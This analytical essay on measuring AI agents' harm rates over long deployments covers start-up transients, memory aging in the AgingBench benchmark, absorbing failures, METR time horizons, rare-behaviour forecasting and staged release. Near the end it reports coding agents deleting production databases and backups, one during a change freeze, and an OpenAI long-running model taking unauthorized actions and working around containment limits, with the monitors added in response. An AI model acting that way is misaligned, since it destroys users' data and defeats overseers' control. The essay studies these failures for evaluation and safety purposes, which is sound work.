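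Suppose an agent can handle refunds by one of two procedures. Procedure A gives the right result 95% of the time and procedure B 80%, but the agent doesn't know this. It tries each procedure 50 times, sees that A works better and uses A from then on. Its long-run error rate is 5%, the same as that of an agent that knew from the start that A was better. But because it tried B 50 times, it makes on average 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 more errors than that agent. This difference is its regret, and later good work doesn't reduce it.

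Experimenting too little can also raise the total. An agent that tries each procedure only five times makes an average of 0.75 extra errors during the trial, but B may well do better by luck. If the agent then uses B permanently, it makes an average of 15 extra errors per hundred refunds. To keep the total low, the agent must learn enough to choose well without devoting too many decisions to learning. For simple problems of this kind, regret under the best methods grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. The average loss per decision then falls toward zero while the total keeps rising slowly, and the average-reward objective does not capture that rise.

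For the settling agent, regret measured against its own settled rate is 0.96 harms for a long run and about 20 for a month of daily resets. The duller agent, with 0.01 harms an hour, has no regret when measured against its own long-run rate, although it causes three times as much harm as the settling agent in an uninterrupted month. A fair comparison therefore needs the same benchmark for both agents. Most guarantees about regret also assume that the learner can recover from any situation, which is false for an agent that can delete the only copy of a database.

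### Getting worse before getting better

The settling agent's rate of harm only ever falls. Other systems settle too, but get much worse first. Suppose an agent running a shop has some number of wrong orders outstanding and some number of misunderstandings in its notes. Each day staff clear a tenth of the wrong orders, and a fifth of the misunderstandings disappear as the agent corrects them. Each misunderstanding also produces five new wrong orders a day. In matrix form,

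(orders tomorrow, misunderstandings tomorrow) = A × (orders today, misunderstandings today),

where the rows of A are (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8).

The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain special combinations of its inputs, called eigenvectors. Here they are 0.9 and 0.8. Both are below one, so every disturbance eventually dies out and the steady state has no wrong orders at all. But start the agent with one misunderstanding and no wrong orders, which is the vector (0, 1):

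| Day | Wrong orders outstanding | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.00 |

The backlog peaks on day six and doesn't fall below one order until day 38. By the end, one misunderstanding has produced 25 wrong orders. An evaluator who ran a one-day test would find only 5 of them, and one who looked only at the steady state would predict none.

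The growth occurs because two quantities that cancel at first shrink at different rates. The starting vector (0, 1) is the sum of two eigenvectors of the matrix, (50, 0) and (−50, 1). The first shrinks by a tenth each day and the second by a fifth, so the 50 and −50 soon stop canceling, and the number of wrong orders on day n is 50 × (0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ). This can happen when the eigenvectors are not at right angles, in which case mathematicians call the matrix non-normal. *Associating the Invariant Subspaces of a Non-Normal Matrix with Transient Effects* (Reuter, 2019) describes such temporary growth as well known. The University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* lists Markov chains among the areas where it matters.

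Engineers met this problem in fluid flow. For a liquid moving between two fixed plates, the standard eigenvalue analysis predicts smooth flow up to a Reynolds number of 5,772, but in laboratories turbulence appears at about 1,000. The Reynolds number rises with the liquid's speed and falls with its viscosity. In *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues*, Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues (1993) attribute the difference to non-normality. A weak swirl along the direction of flow moves fast liquid into slow regions and slow liquid into fast ones, creating streaks much stronger than the swirl. Small disturbances can grow this way by a factor of about 100,000, even though every eigenvector decays when taken alone. For a liquid between two plates that slide past each other, eigenvalue analysis predicts stability at every speed, yet experimenters have seen turbulence at Reynolds numbers as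 low as 350.

Ecologists call a stable system reactive if some small disturbances grow at first. Yang, Coyte and colleagues (2023), in *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, measure reactivity by the fastest rate at which any disturbance can grow at the moment it occurs. In a simple two-species case, disturbances to each species fade at rate 1 and the second species affects the first with strength a, so the fastest initial growth rate is a/2 − 1. The system is stable for every a, but reactive only when a is above 2.

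Yang and colleagues simulated communities of 50 species and disturbed them once or repeatedly. Both reactive and non-reactive communities recovered from a single disturbance, but the reactive ones were more likely to lose species under frequent disturbances. The comparison does not isolate reactivity, because species in the reactive communities also limited their own population growth only a tenth as strongly. Yang and colleagues also examined seven real communities of microbes. All six natural ones were reactive, though each had only four or five kinds of microbe.

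In the shop example, if repeated disturbances add one new misunderstanding to the notes every day, the backlog levels off at 250 wrong orders. A software update, a new supplier or a reset could each be such a disturbance. The work on fluids, food webs and microbes does not establish whether real agents respond like the matrix, which has to be tested empirically. The mathematics shows only that an agent can approach a safe steady state without getting safer every day.

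### When the start outlasts the deployment

Start-up phases can also be very long. In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues collect cases in which a population looked settled for years and then changed quickly without any new cause. In one study of about 70 shallow Dutch lakes, a temporary drop in water level let plants grow and the water clear. When the level rose again, some lakes turned murky at once, but others stayed clear for more than four years, even though the clear state was no longer stable. Hastings and colleagues compare such a system to a ball on a nearly flat slope, which stays almost in place for a long time before rolling away.

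Their other examples last from a few weeks for plankton to as long as a century for species that slowly die out after losing their habitat. *Long-living transients in ecological models* (Morozov, Feudel and colleagues, 2025), a later review by many of the same researchers, describes transients that last for hundreds of generations. Hastings and colleagues conclude that the long-run state is often the wrong thing for ecologists to study, but they don't recommend very short periods either. The right period is the one that matters for the decision at hand, which for an agent is its deployment horizon. If an agent needs two years to settle and its owner replaces it after one, it will only ever show start-up behavior.

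Lakes in temperate climates have a natural equivalent of the daily reset. Each winter returns the plankton to roughly their starting condition, so the community never reaches equilibrium and spends every summer in a transient. If biologists discarded that transient as a warm-up period, they would have no summer data left.

### Starts that exist only in the test

Defenders of deletion make a good point when they reply that the start of a test is often not the start of a deployment. The simulated factory that starts empty is one example. Grassmann gives another, simulations in which every individual begins with identical characteristics. This is convenient for the programmer, but a real population would almost never be like that.

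Testers may likewise start every run with an empty memory, while the company that buys the agent copies in notes from an agent that has already settled. Suppose the copying works nine times out of ten, so that a tenth of the company's daily sessions start in the unsettled condition. The expected harm in a month is then about 3.5. Counting the tester's first hours at full weight would give 21.6, about six times too high, while leaving them out and using the long-run rate alone would give 1.44, which is too low.

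Evaluators should therefore weight the early data by the share of real runs that will begin in the same way. The agent Luna, for example, forgot to staff its shop on opening day. That failure is directly relevant to an agent that will open another new shop, but much less relevant to one that will take over a shop with employees and a working rota.

An artificial start can also be too easy. Testers tend to supply working passwords, tidy folders and a clear description of the task, but an agent that replaces a departing employee may inherit unpaid invoices, contradictory instructions and an angry supplier. If the worst early harms come from these problems, they won't occur in the test, and the evaluator will underestimate them even if the average includes the first day.

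## The view that a deployed agent never reaches a steady state

Suppose an agent keeps a company's books for three years. Its notes grow longer every week, suppliers and tax rules change, and at the start of the third year the company gives it a new model. The agent causes one harm a month in the first year, four a month in the second and one a month in the third. The three-year average is two a month, which doesn't match the rate in any of those years.

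Some people think that many long-running agents never reach a steady state after deployment. If they are right, an evaluator who discards start-up data to estimate these agents' long-run rate is trying to estimate something that doesn't exist. The evaluator can't measure a start-up surplus either, because that surplus is defined relative to the long-run rate.

### What would have to stop changing

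Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe how an agent's memory changes from one conversation, or session, to the next:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ).

Here Mₜ is the memory before session t, Hₜ is the conversation in that session, and U is the procedure that writes the memory. The procedure's settings, θ, include the model that does the writing and any word limit.

If the model θ never changed, the memory had a maximum size, and every conversation were drawn from the same distribution, the memory would be a Markov chain with finitely many states and would usually settle into a steady state. A real deployment can violate all three conditions, because notes accumulate, outside events change what users say, and operators replace the model. The agent may also do something irreversible, such as deleting data with no backup.

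Accumulation affects only agents that carry something over between sessions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that a system with a very long context window still has no lasting memory if every session starts from scratch.

### AgingBench

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure how reliability changes as an agent's memory builds up. They plant facts, such as the user's library membership number, in a series of synthetic conversations and later ask the agent about them. The agent answers without changing its memory, and a program checks the answers against a key. The six scenarios are a research assistant, a lifestyle assistant, a record of project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and an assistant for travel, shopping and email. The experiments used ten memory systems and six GPT and Claude models, in more than 400 runs of 50 to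 200 sessions each.

They distinguish four kinds of aging:

| Kind of aging | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summarizing or rewriting drops a detail | Share of early facts missing from memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy from session 8 to session 50 on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | Share of changed facts for which it gives the wrong version at session 50 |
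| Maintenance | A change to the agent, such as a new model, removes knowledge | Extra share of stored facts lost, compared with a run without the change |

The main experiments lasted 50 sessions, and the agent received all the fixed facts in the first eight. Accuracy generally fell after that, but how much depended heavily on the model. When GPT-4o mini had the entire history in its context, its accuracy on these facts fell from 93% to 8%. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no measurable fall and was still at 97% at session 50.

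The memory system also made a large difference. These are the losses for six of the ten systems with GPT-6 Luna, in percentage points:

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the full record) | 0 | 37 | 54 | n/a |
| MemoryOS (searches pages and summaries) | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| SimpleMem (searches extracted notes) | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
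| Self-managed (the model edits a notebook) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize (rewrites one summary) | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating (latest session plus a summary) | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

Systems that keep everything tend to return old versions of a fact, while those that rewrite a summary tend to lose facts that never changed. A stronger model helps most when it also writes the memory. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude Haiku 5.5 raised accuracy at session 50 from 19% to 92% with the self-managed notebook, but only from 58% to 69% with Naive RAG, where the search step selects what the model reads.

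Questions about the history of a fact were harder still. In 200-session runs, GPT-6 Luna was given the whole record and asked how many versions of a value there had been. It answered correctly 92% of the time when there were six versions and 6% when there were thirty.

An agent's memory can change suddenly. In one case, GPT-4o mini kept a notebook that included the user's favorite cosmetics brand, misfiled as a store. After session 24, it deleted 86 notes in one update and kept five. The notebook had grown to 126 notes by session 50, but the user had named the brand only once, in session 4. When asked for the user's favorite, the agent confidently gave the favorite brand of the user's college roommate.

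### Finding the fault

The same wrong answer can have different causes, so Zhu and colleagues repeat each question under three conditions. In the first, the agent works as usual. In the second, a perfect search hands it every relevant item from its own memory, including misleading ones. In the third, it gets the relevant parts of the original conversations. If accuracy is 60%, 80% and 95% in turn, then 20 points of error come from retrieval, 15 from what the agent wrote down, and the remaining 5 from how it used the information. (Memories that sit entirely in the prompt have no search step. For those, the test is whether the answer is still in the text.)

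In one example, the question was which banking service the user's budgeting app worked with. Six of seven systems named the bank that worked with another person's app. Perfect search corrected the answer for three of them. The other three needed the original conversations, because their memories no longer linked the right bank to the user's app. An operator would have to improve search in the first three and note-taking in the other three.

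### How far these results support the view

AgingBench shows that an agent's reliability can fall substantially while the model's weights stay fixed, but it doesn't show that the fall never ends. A memory that has already lost 97% of the early facts has few left to lose, so it may be settling at a very poor level. The best combinations barely aged. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the self-managed notebook lost no more than four points on any of the four measures.

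The benchmark also follows one group of facts as they get older. A town's average age can stay the same while every resident ages, because children are born and old people die. Similarly, an agent that forgets most things after a month could still give service of steady quality if its users always ask about a similar mix of new and old matters.

AgingBench's main limitation for safety is that it measures loss of reliability, not harm. The harm from forgetting could range from none, for a cosmetics brand, to death, for an allergy. Its questions also don't test whether an agent loses its safety instructions or drifts from its goal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

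The 50-session runs contain as much competing material as Zhu and colleagues would otherwise spread over 200 sessions, which probably speeds up aging. But most questions ask directly for a name or number, which pushes the results in the opposite direction, because accuracy was lower when the agent had to use the same fact in a task, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist."

### Replacing the model

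To measure maintenance aging, Zhu and colleagues run the same conversations twice, and in one run they replace the model that writes the memory when they reach session 30. The model that reads the memory and answers is the same in both runs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the replacement.

When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the agent lost 18 percentage points more of its stored facts. When Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the agent lost 21 points fewer. These are averages over 18 series of conversations, and the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 and 30 points.

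Switching to a newer model can make an agent worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent lost an extra 64 points. Haiku 5.5 had also lost more facts when it kept such a memory from the beginning, 88% compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. An evaluator who tested Haiku 5.5 only with an empty memory would have missed its effect on existing notes.

Incident data from before a model replacement describe a different agent, so an evaluator should report the periods before and after it separately. The second period begins with its own start-up phase, which is unusual because the new model starts with notes that another model wrote.

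### Runs that end

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Fortune (2025) describes an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

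An absorbing state is a condition that a run can never leave. An agent would enter one by deleting the only copy of a company's data. The startup PocketOS at least partly escaped this state because its cloud provider helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

If every run eventually enters an absorbing state, the only steady state is one in which all runs have ended. *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025) explains that this steady state gives no information about how the process behaves beforehand. But the runs still going may look settled. Their behavior is quasi-stationary if the probability of being in each state, calculated among those runs alone, no longer changes with time.

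For example, suppose an agent's files are either tidy or cluttered. Tidy files become cluttered with probability 0.12 each day. Cluttered files become tidy with probability 0.15, stay cluttered with probability 0.80, and with probability 0.05 the agent deletes something irreplaceable and the run ends. Leaving out the ended runs gives the transition table

S = (0.88, 0.12; 0.15, 0.80),

with one row for tidy files and one for cluttered files. Multiplying the starting probabilities by Sⁿ gives the share of all runs in each condition on day n, a method set out in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for the Voter Model on Complete Bipartite Graphs* (2020). Dividing by the total gives the shares among survivors. Here are the results for 1,000 runs that start tidy:

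| Day | Runs still going | Cluttered, among those | Chance of ending the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 956 | 33% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 873 | 39% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 584 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 142 | 40% | 2.0% |

The last column is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a run still going will fail. An evaluator who looked at only the surviving runs would find the same behavior on day 30 as on day 100, although 442 more runs had ended in between. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) proves that the hazard rate is constant once behavior is quasi-stationary.

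A run reaches this settled phase only if it settles before it ends. Méléard and Villemonais simulate a population of up to 100 that a catastrophe can wipe out at any moment. When the catastrophe rate is about a hundredth of the settling rate, nearly all populations survive long enough to settle. When the rates are equal, about 5% do, and when the catastrophe rate is five times the settling rate, fewer than one in a million do. By analogy, an agent that needs months to settle but usually does something irreversible within days will not have a settled phase worth measuring.

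A steady hazard rate can also mislead, because the survivors may differ from the agents that failed. Suppose half of all deployments have a constant hazard rate of 0.10 a day and the other half 0.01. The average rate among surviving deployments starts at 0.055 and falls to about 0.016 by day 30 because most of the higher-risk deployments have ended, even though no individual agent has become safer. Demographers know this effect from human death rates, which can level off in extreme old age. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026) shows that this leveling can happen even if every individual's risk keeps rising, because frail people die first.

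### Software aging and the bathtub curve

Engineers have studied a similar problem, software aging, in ordinary programs since the 1990s. Software aging is the gradual decline of a program that runs for a long time, often because it fails to release memory it no longer needs. Researchers have found it in systems including web servers, databases and Android phones, according to *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026). Agents that write their own tools may add to the problem. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), all four applications written by language models showed clear signs of aging.

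The software that runs language models ages too, though slowly. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six set-ups under load for 36 hours each and found memory leaks in all of them. At the measured rates, the leaks in the three main set-ups would come to between 1 and 110 megabytes over 30 days, too little to cause trouble. Response times and error rates hardly changed. The exact leak rates are uncertain because they ran each set-up only once. But the study tested language-model systems directly, and it suggests that over a month an agent's notes are a more likely source of aging than the software that runs the model.

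*A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for one model of a program, that the failure rate approaches a constant without leaks and increases as leaks accumulate. The equivalent question for an agent is whether its mistaken notes accumulate or it corrects them as fast as it makes them.

Reliability engineers often draw a product's failure rate as a bathtub curve. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes a rate that is high at first and falls quickly for several weeks or months, stays roughly constant for most of the product's useful life, and rises at the end as parts wear out. NIST bases this on many years of data on mechanical and electronic products. Nobody has yet shown that agents follow the same pattern. If they do, a rate from the flat middle could be useful for a long time, even though it is not a true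 steady state.

### Planned restarts

The standard remedy for software aging is to restart the program before it fails. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) define this as stopping an application gracefully and immediately restarting it "at a clean internal state," and they recommend doing it when the server is least busy. In *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995) note that a restart may only postpone a crash and that it takes time away from the program's work.

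An agent that restarts with an empty memory also repeats its beginner's mistakes. Suppose the settling agent from the earlier sections also ages, so that its rate of harm rises by 0.00001 an hour for every hour since its last reset. If the operator resets it every T hours, it causes an average of

0.002 + 0.96(1 − e^(−T/20))/T + 0.000005T

harms an hour. The middle term is the cost of returning to the start, and the last is the cost of aging.

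| Time between resets | Average harms per 720 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 21.7 |
| 3 days | 11.0 |
| 18 days | 4.6 |
| 60 days | 7.1 |
| 1 year | 33.1 |

The best interval between resets is about √(2 × 0.96/0.00001) = 438 hours, or 18 days. The agent is safest only 110 hours after a reset, but resetting it then would repeat the riskier start-up period too often. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* derives schedules for ordinary software that minimize the long-run cost per unit of time.

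Operators can also reduce the work lost when a program restarts. Garg, Huang and colleagues, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, combine restarts with saved checkpoints, so that a program can resume from an earlier point. The equivalent for an agent would be to restore a copy of its memory that someone has checked. But the copy would gradually go out of date, and the agent would then make the errors that AgingBench classes as revision aging.

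### Measuring an agent that keeps changing

Defenders of measurement reply that an evaluator doesn't need a steady state to count harms over a fixed period. NIST defines an average failure rate for any interval, such as a product's first 40,000 hours, whether or not the rate is constant. The company with the bookkeeping agent could report one harm a month, then four, then one, and all three figures would be correct.

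Shorter periods follow change more closely but contain fewer events. If an agent causes one harm a month on average and harms occur at random, 37% of months will have none. Results from a fixed period also describe only what has already happened. To predict next year from this year, the evaluator must assume the agent and its surroundings will change little, or in some known way.

A stronger reply applies to agents that are reset regularly. If each reset returns the agent to the same condition and its work stays similar, the probabilities of harm are the same in every cycle. The rate of harm still changes within a cycle, but the average over many cycles approaches a fixed value, which is the expected number of harms per cycle divided by the cycle's length. An evaluator can estimate this value from separate cycles, even if the agent would never reach a steady state without resets.

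This works only for what a reset restores. Clearing an agent's memory does not bring back a customer who has left, make a leaked password secret again, or undo a model replacement. With an 18-day cycle and a new model every 90 days, the evaluator gets five cycles per model. The aging agent in the example would cause about 14 harms in those 90 days, so the estimated rate would typically be off by about a quarter.

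## The view that short tests and monitored release are enough

A company that replaces its agent's model every 90 days can't wait 90 days for a test result, because by then it will be about to replace the model again. Some people therefore favor many short tests before release, followed by a cautious release. Evaluators measure the rate of harm in the first hours and assume it will stay the same. The developer then gives the agent to a few users, monitors it to catch problems the short tests missed, and stops it if something goes wrong.

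### What a long test costs

Even fairly short tests take a lot of work. The research organization METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model takes about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but broken tasks, software failures and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. METR also pays skilled people to do many of the same tasks, to find out how long they take a human. In a note on the method's limitations, published by METR in January 2026, one of the researchers behind the measure calls building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive".

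Long tasks are especially scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours (METR, 2026), and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a METR update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

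New models can replace old ones before a long test is finished. METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025, and its result for Claude Opus 4.6 nine weeks later. A six-month test of Opus 4.5 would have ended long after many users had switched to a newer model.

If an agent's rate of harm is constant, evaluators can save time by running many copies at once, because only the total number of hours matters. Running 1,000 copies for an hour each provides as much information about the rate as running one copy for six weeks. But this shortcut fails if the rate changes during a run. A thousand one-hour tests of the settling agent from the earlier sections would produce about 49 harms, while a single 1,000-hour run would produce about three.

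### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known argument for a constant failure rate is in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It builds on METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by how long a human expert needs.

Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Suppose a task consists of n equal steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The agent then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If h is the 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length T is

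P(success) = 2^(−T/h).

Setting this probability equal to 0.8 gives the length of task that the agent completes 80% of the time, T = h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322h. For an agent with a 2-hour horizon, that is about 39 minutes. The length falls to about 18 minutes for 90% success and to less than 2 minutes for 99%. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the same agent, which completes half of 2-hour tasks, completes a quarter of 4-hour tasks.

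Ord called h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. A radioactive atom that has survived for an hour is just as likely to decay in the next minute as a new one. If agents failed in the same way, an evaluator could learn everything about their failure rate from the first minutes of work.

The hours in this formula, however, are hours of human work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can safely run alone for two hours. Applying the half-life to harm is also an analogy, because METR counts failed tasks rather than harms. An agent that leaks a password while finishing a program still counts as successful, and one that gives up on the program may have hurt nobody.

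Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. It fit some agents better and others worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while the exponential curve predicts 0.322. Ord thought this difference was within the margin of error but had not yet done a formal statistical comparison.

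Humans were the clearest exception. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the average might be misleading because it combined people of different ability.

### Later tests of the half-life

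Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. In effect, it replaces T/h in Ord's formula with (T/h)^k. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is less than 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This convinced Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*).

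*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve time at all. A task's length could simply indicate its difficulty, much as a chess rating indicates an opponent's strength. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon h completes a task of length T with probability h/(h + T). All three curves can describe an agent with a 2-hour horizon:

| | Constant rate | Length as difficulty | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
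|---|---|---|---|
| Task length for 50% success | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Task length for 80% success | 39 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Task length for 99% success | 104 seconds | 73 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The curves agree in the middle, where most of the informative data are, but differ greatly at the ends. Ord notes that a Weibull curve fitted to METR's data gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own type of curve gives, and the data aren't enough to determine which is right. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The choice of curve also affects the more familiar horizons. When METR tried reasonable alternatives for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

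Hamilton's result also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. The average rate can appear to fall simply because some tasks are harder than others, as it did in the earlier example that mixed higher-risk and lower-risk deployments. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If task length alone determined its chances, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail at most about 7% of the time.

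Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no Weibull curve, or curve of the type METR uses, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao also found that the start of a long task can be harder than the same steps on their own. In one experiment with chains of simple arithmetic, the language model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. This wasn't agent work, and in a follow-up experiment most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. But long jobs for agents may also start with longer instructions and more files, and a short test would then underestimate how hard even their first hour is.

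For an evaluator who scales up a short test, a rising rate is the dangerous case, and the METR curves don't exclude it.

### Forecasting rare behavior from short samples

Some harms are too rare to appear in a short test, even if they occur at a constant rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast them from a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, like those that users will send. For each query, the evaluator estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the harmful behavior. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated this from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of a specific harmful answer, because waiting for a one-in-a-million answer to appear would take too long.

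The evaluator then converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The evaluator fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected after release.

For example, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries:

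| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably show nothing wrong, but a set of 100,000 queries is likely to include one that produces the behavior about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests, the method underestimated the riskiest query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

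The method assumes that queries in the test and after release come from the same distribution. Testing with real users makes this more plausible, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it "does not handle temporal shifts." Such shifts could be a minor problem for a chatbot that answers unrelated questions, but they are a serious one for a long-running agent, whose prompt in hour 500 may include notes it wrote in the previous 499 hours. No sample from the first hour contains such a prompt, so sampling more first hours can reveal rarer first-hour behavior but not behavior that starts later. An evaluator could apply the method to prompts from hour 500, but only after running an agent for that long.

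### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems that appeared when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model. While pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes took actions that users had not authorized and worked around limits meant to contain it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior, so the company paused access.

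OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and improved the model's training. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A short test could easily miss that kind of weakness. OpenAI also added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of the model's actions instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it.

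Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks after access resumed. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no counts, the model does not always repeat its earlier actions in a replay, and OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same kinds of incident that had prompted them.

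OpenAI concluded that a useful evaluation should "reflect the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment," where a trajectory is everything the model does during a run. This is an argument against relying on short tests for a model that will work for days. But OpenAI also concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," and that developers therefore need to combine tests with close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release. On this second point, it agrees with people who favor monitored release.

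### Who bears the early risk

Staged release worked in this case, in that a small group of users found a problem the tests had missed and OpenAI stopped the model before more people had access. The potential benefit is large. A company that gives the settling agent to 1,000 customers at once should expect about 1,150 harms in the first 100 hours. If it starts with ten customers, it should expect about 12. If it can then remove the start-up surplus before releasing the agent to the other 990, they will suffer about 198 harms in their first 100 hours, which brings the total to about 210 instead of 1,150.

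But each of the first ten customers still suffers 1.15 harms on average, nearly six times as many as each later customer. Some customers have to be first, and monitoring often detects a harm only because it has happened to one of them. OpenAI's first users were its own staff, who could be told about the risk, but outsiders still saw and used the result of one unauthorized action before OpenAI withdrew it. A shop's customers may not know that they are part of a trial. A developer can reduce the danger by starting with informed volunteers and with work that is easy to undo.

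A small first stage can also miss rare harms. If an agent causes a serious harm once in 10,000 hours, ten copies running for 100 hours each have about a 10% chance of revealing it. A thousand copies running for 100 hours each would cause about ten such harms. A larger first group makes the problem easier to find but exposes more people to it.

Monitoring helps only if someone or something can act in time. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, so an alert to a manager would have come too late. A monitor has to block such an action before it happens. Outsiders will find it hard to judge from a company's own account whether its monitor will do so reliably. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces independent evaluations of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

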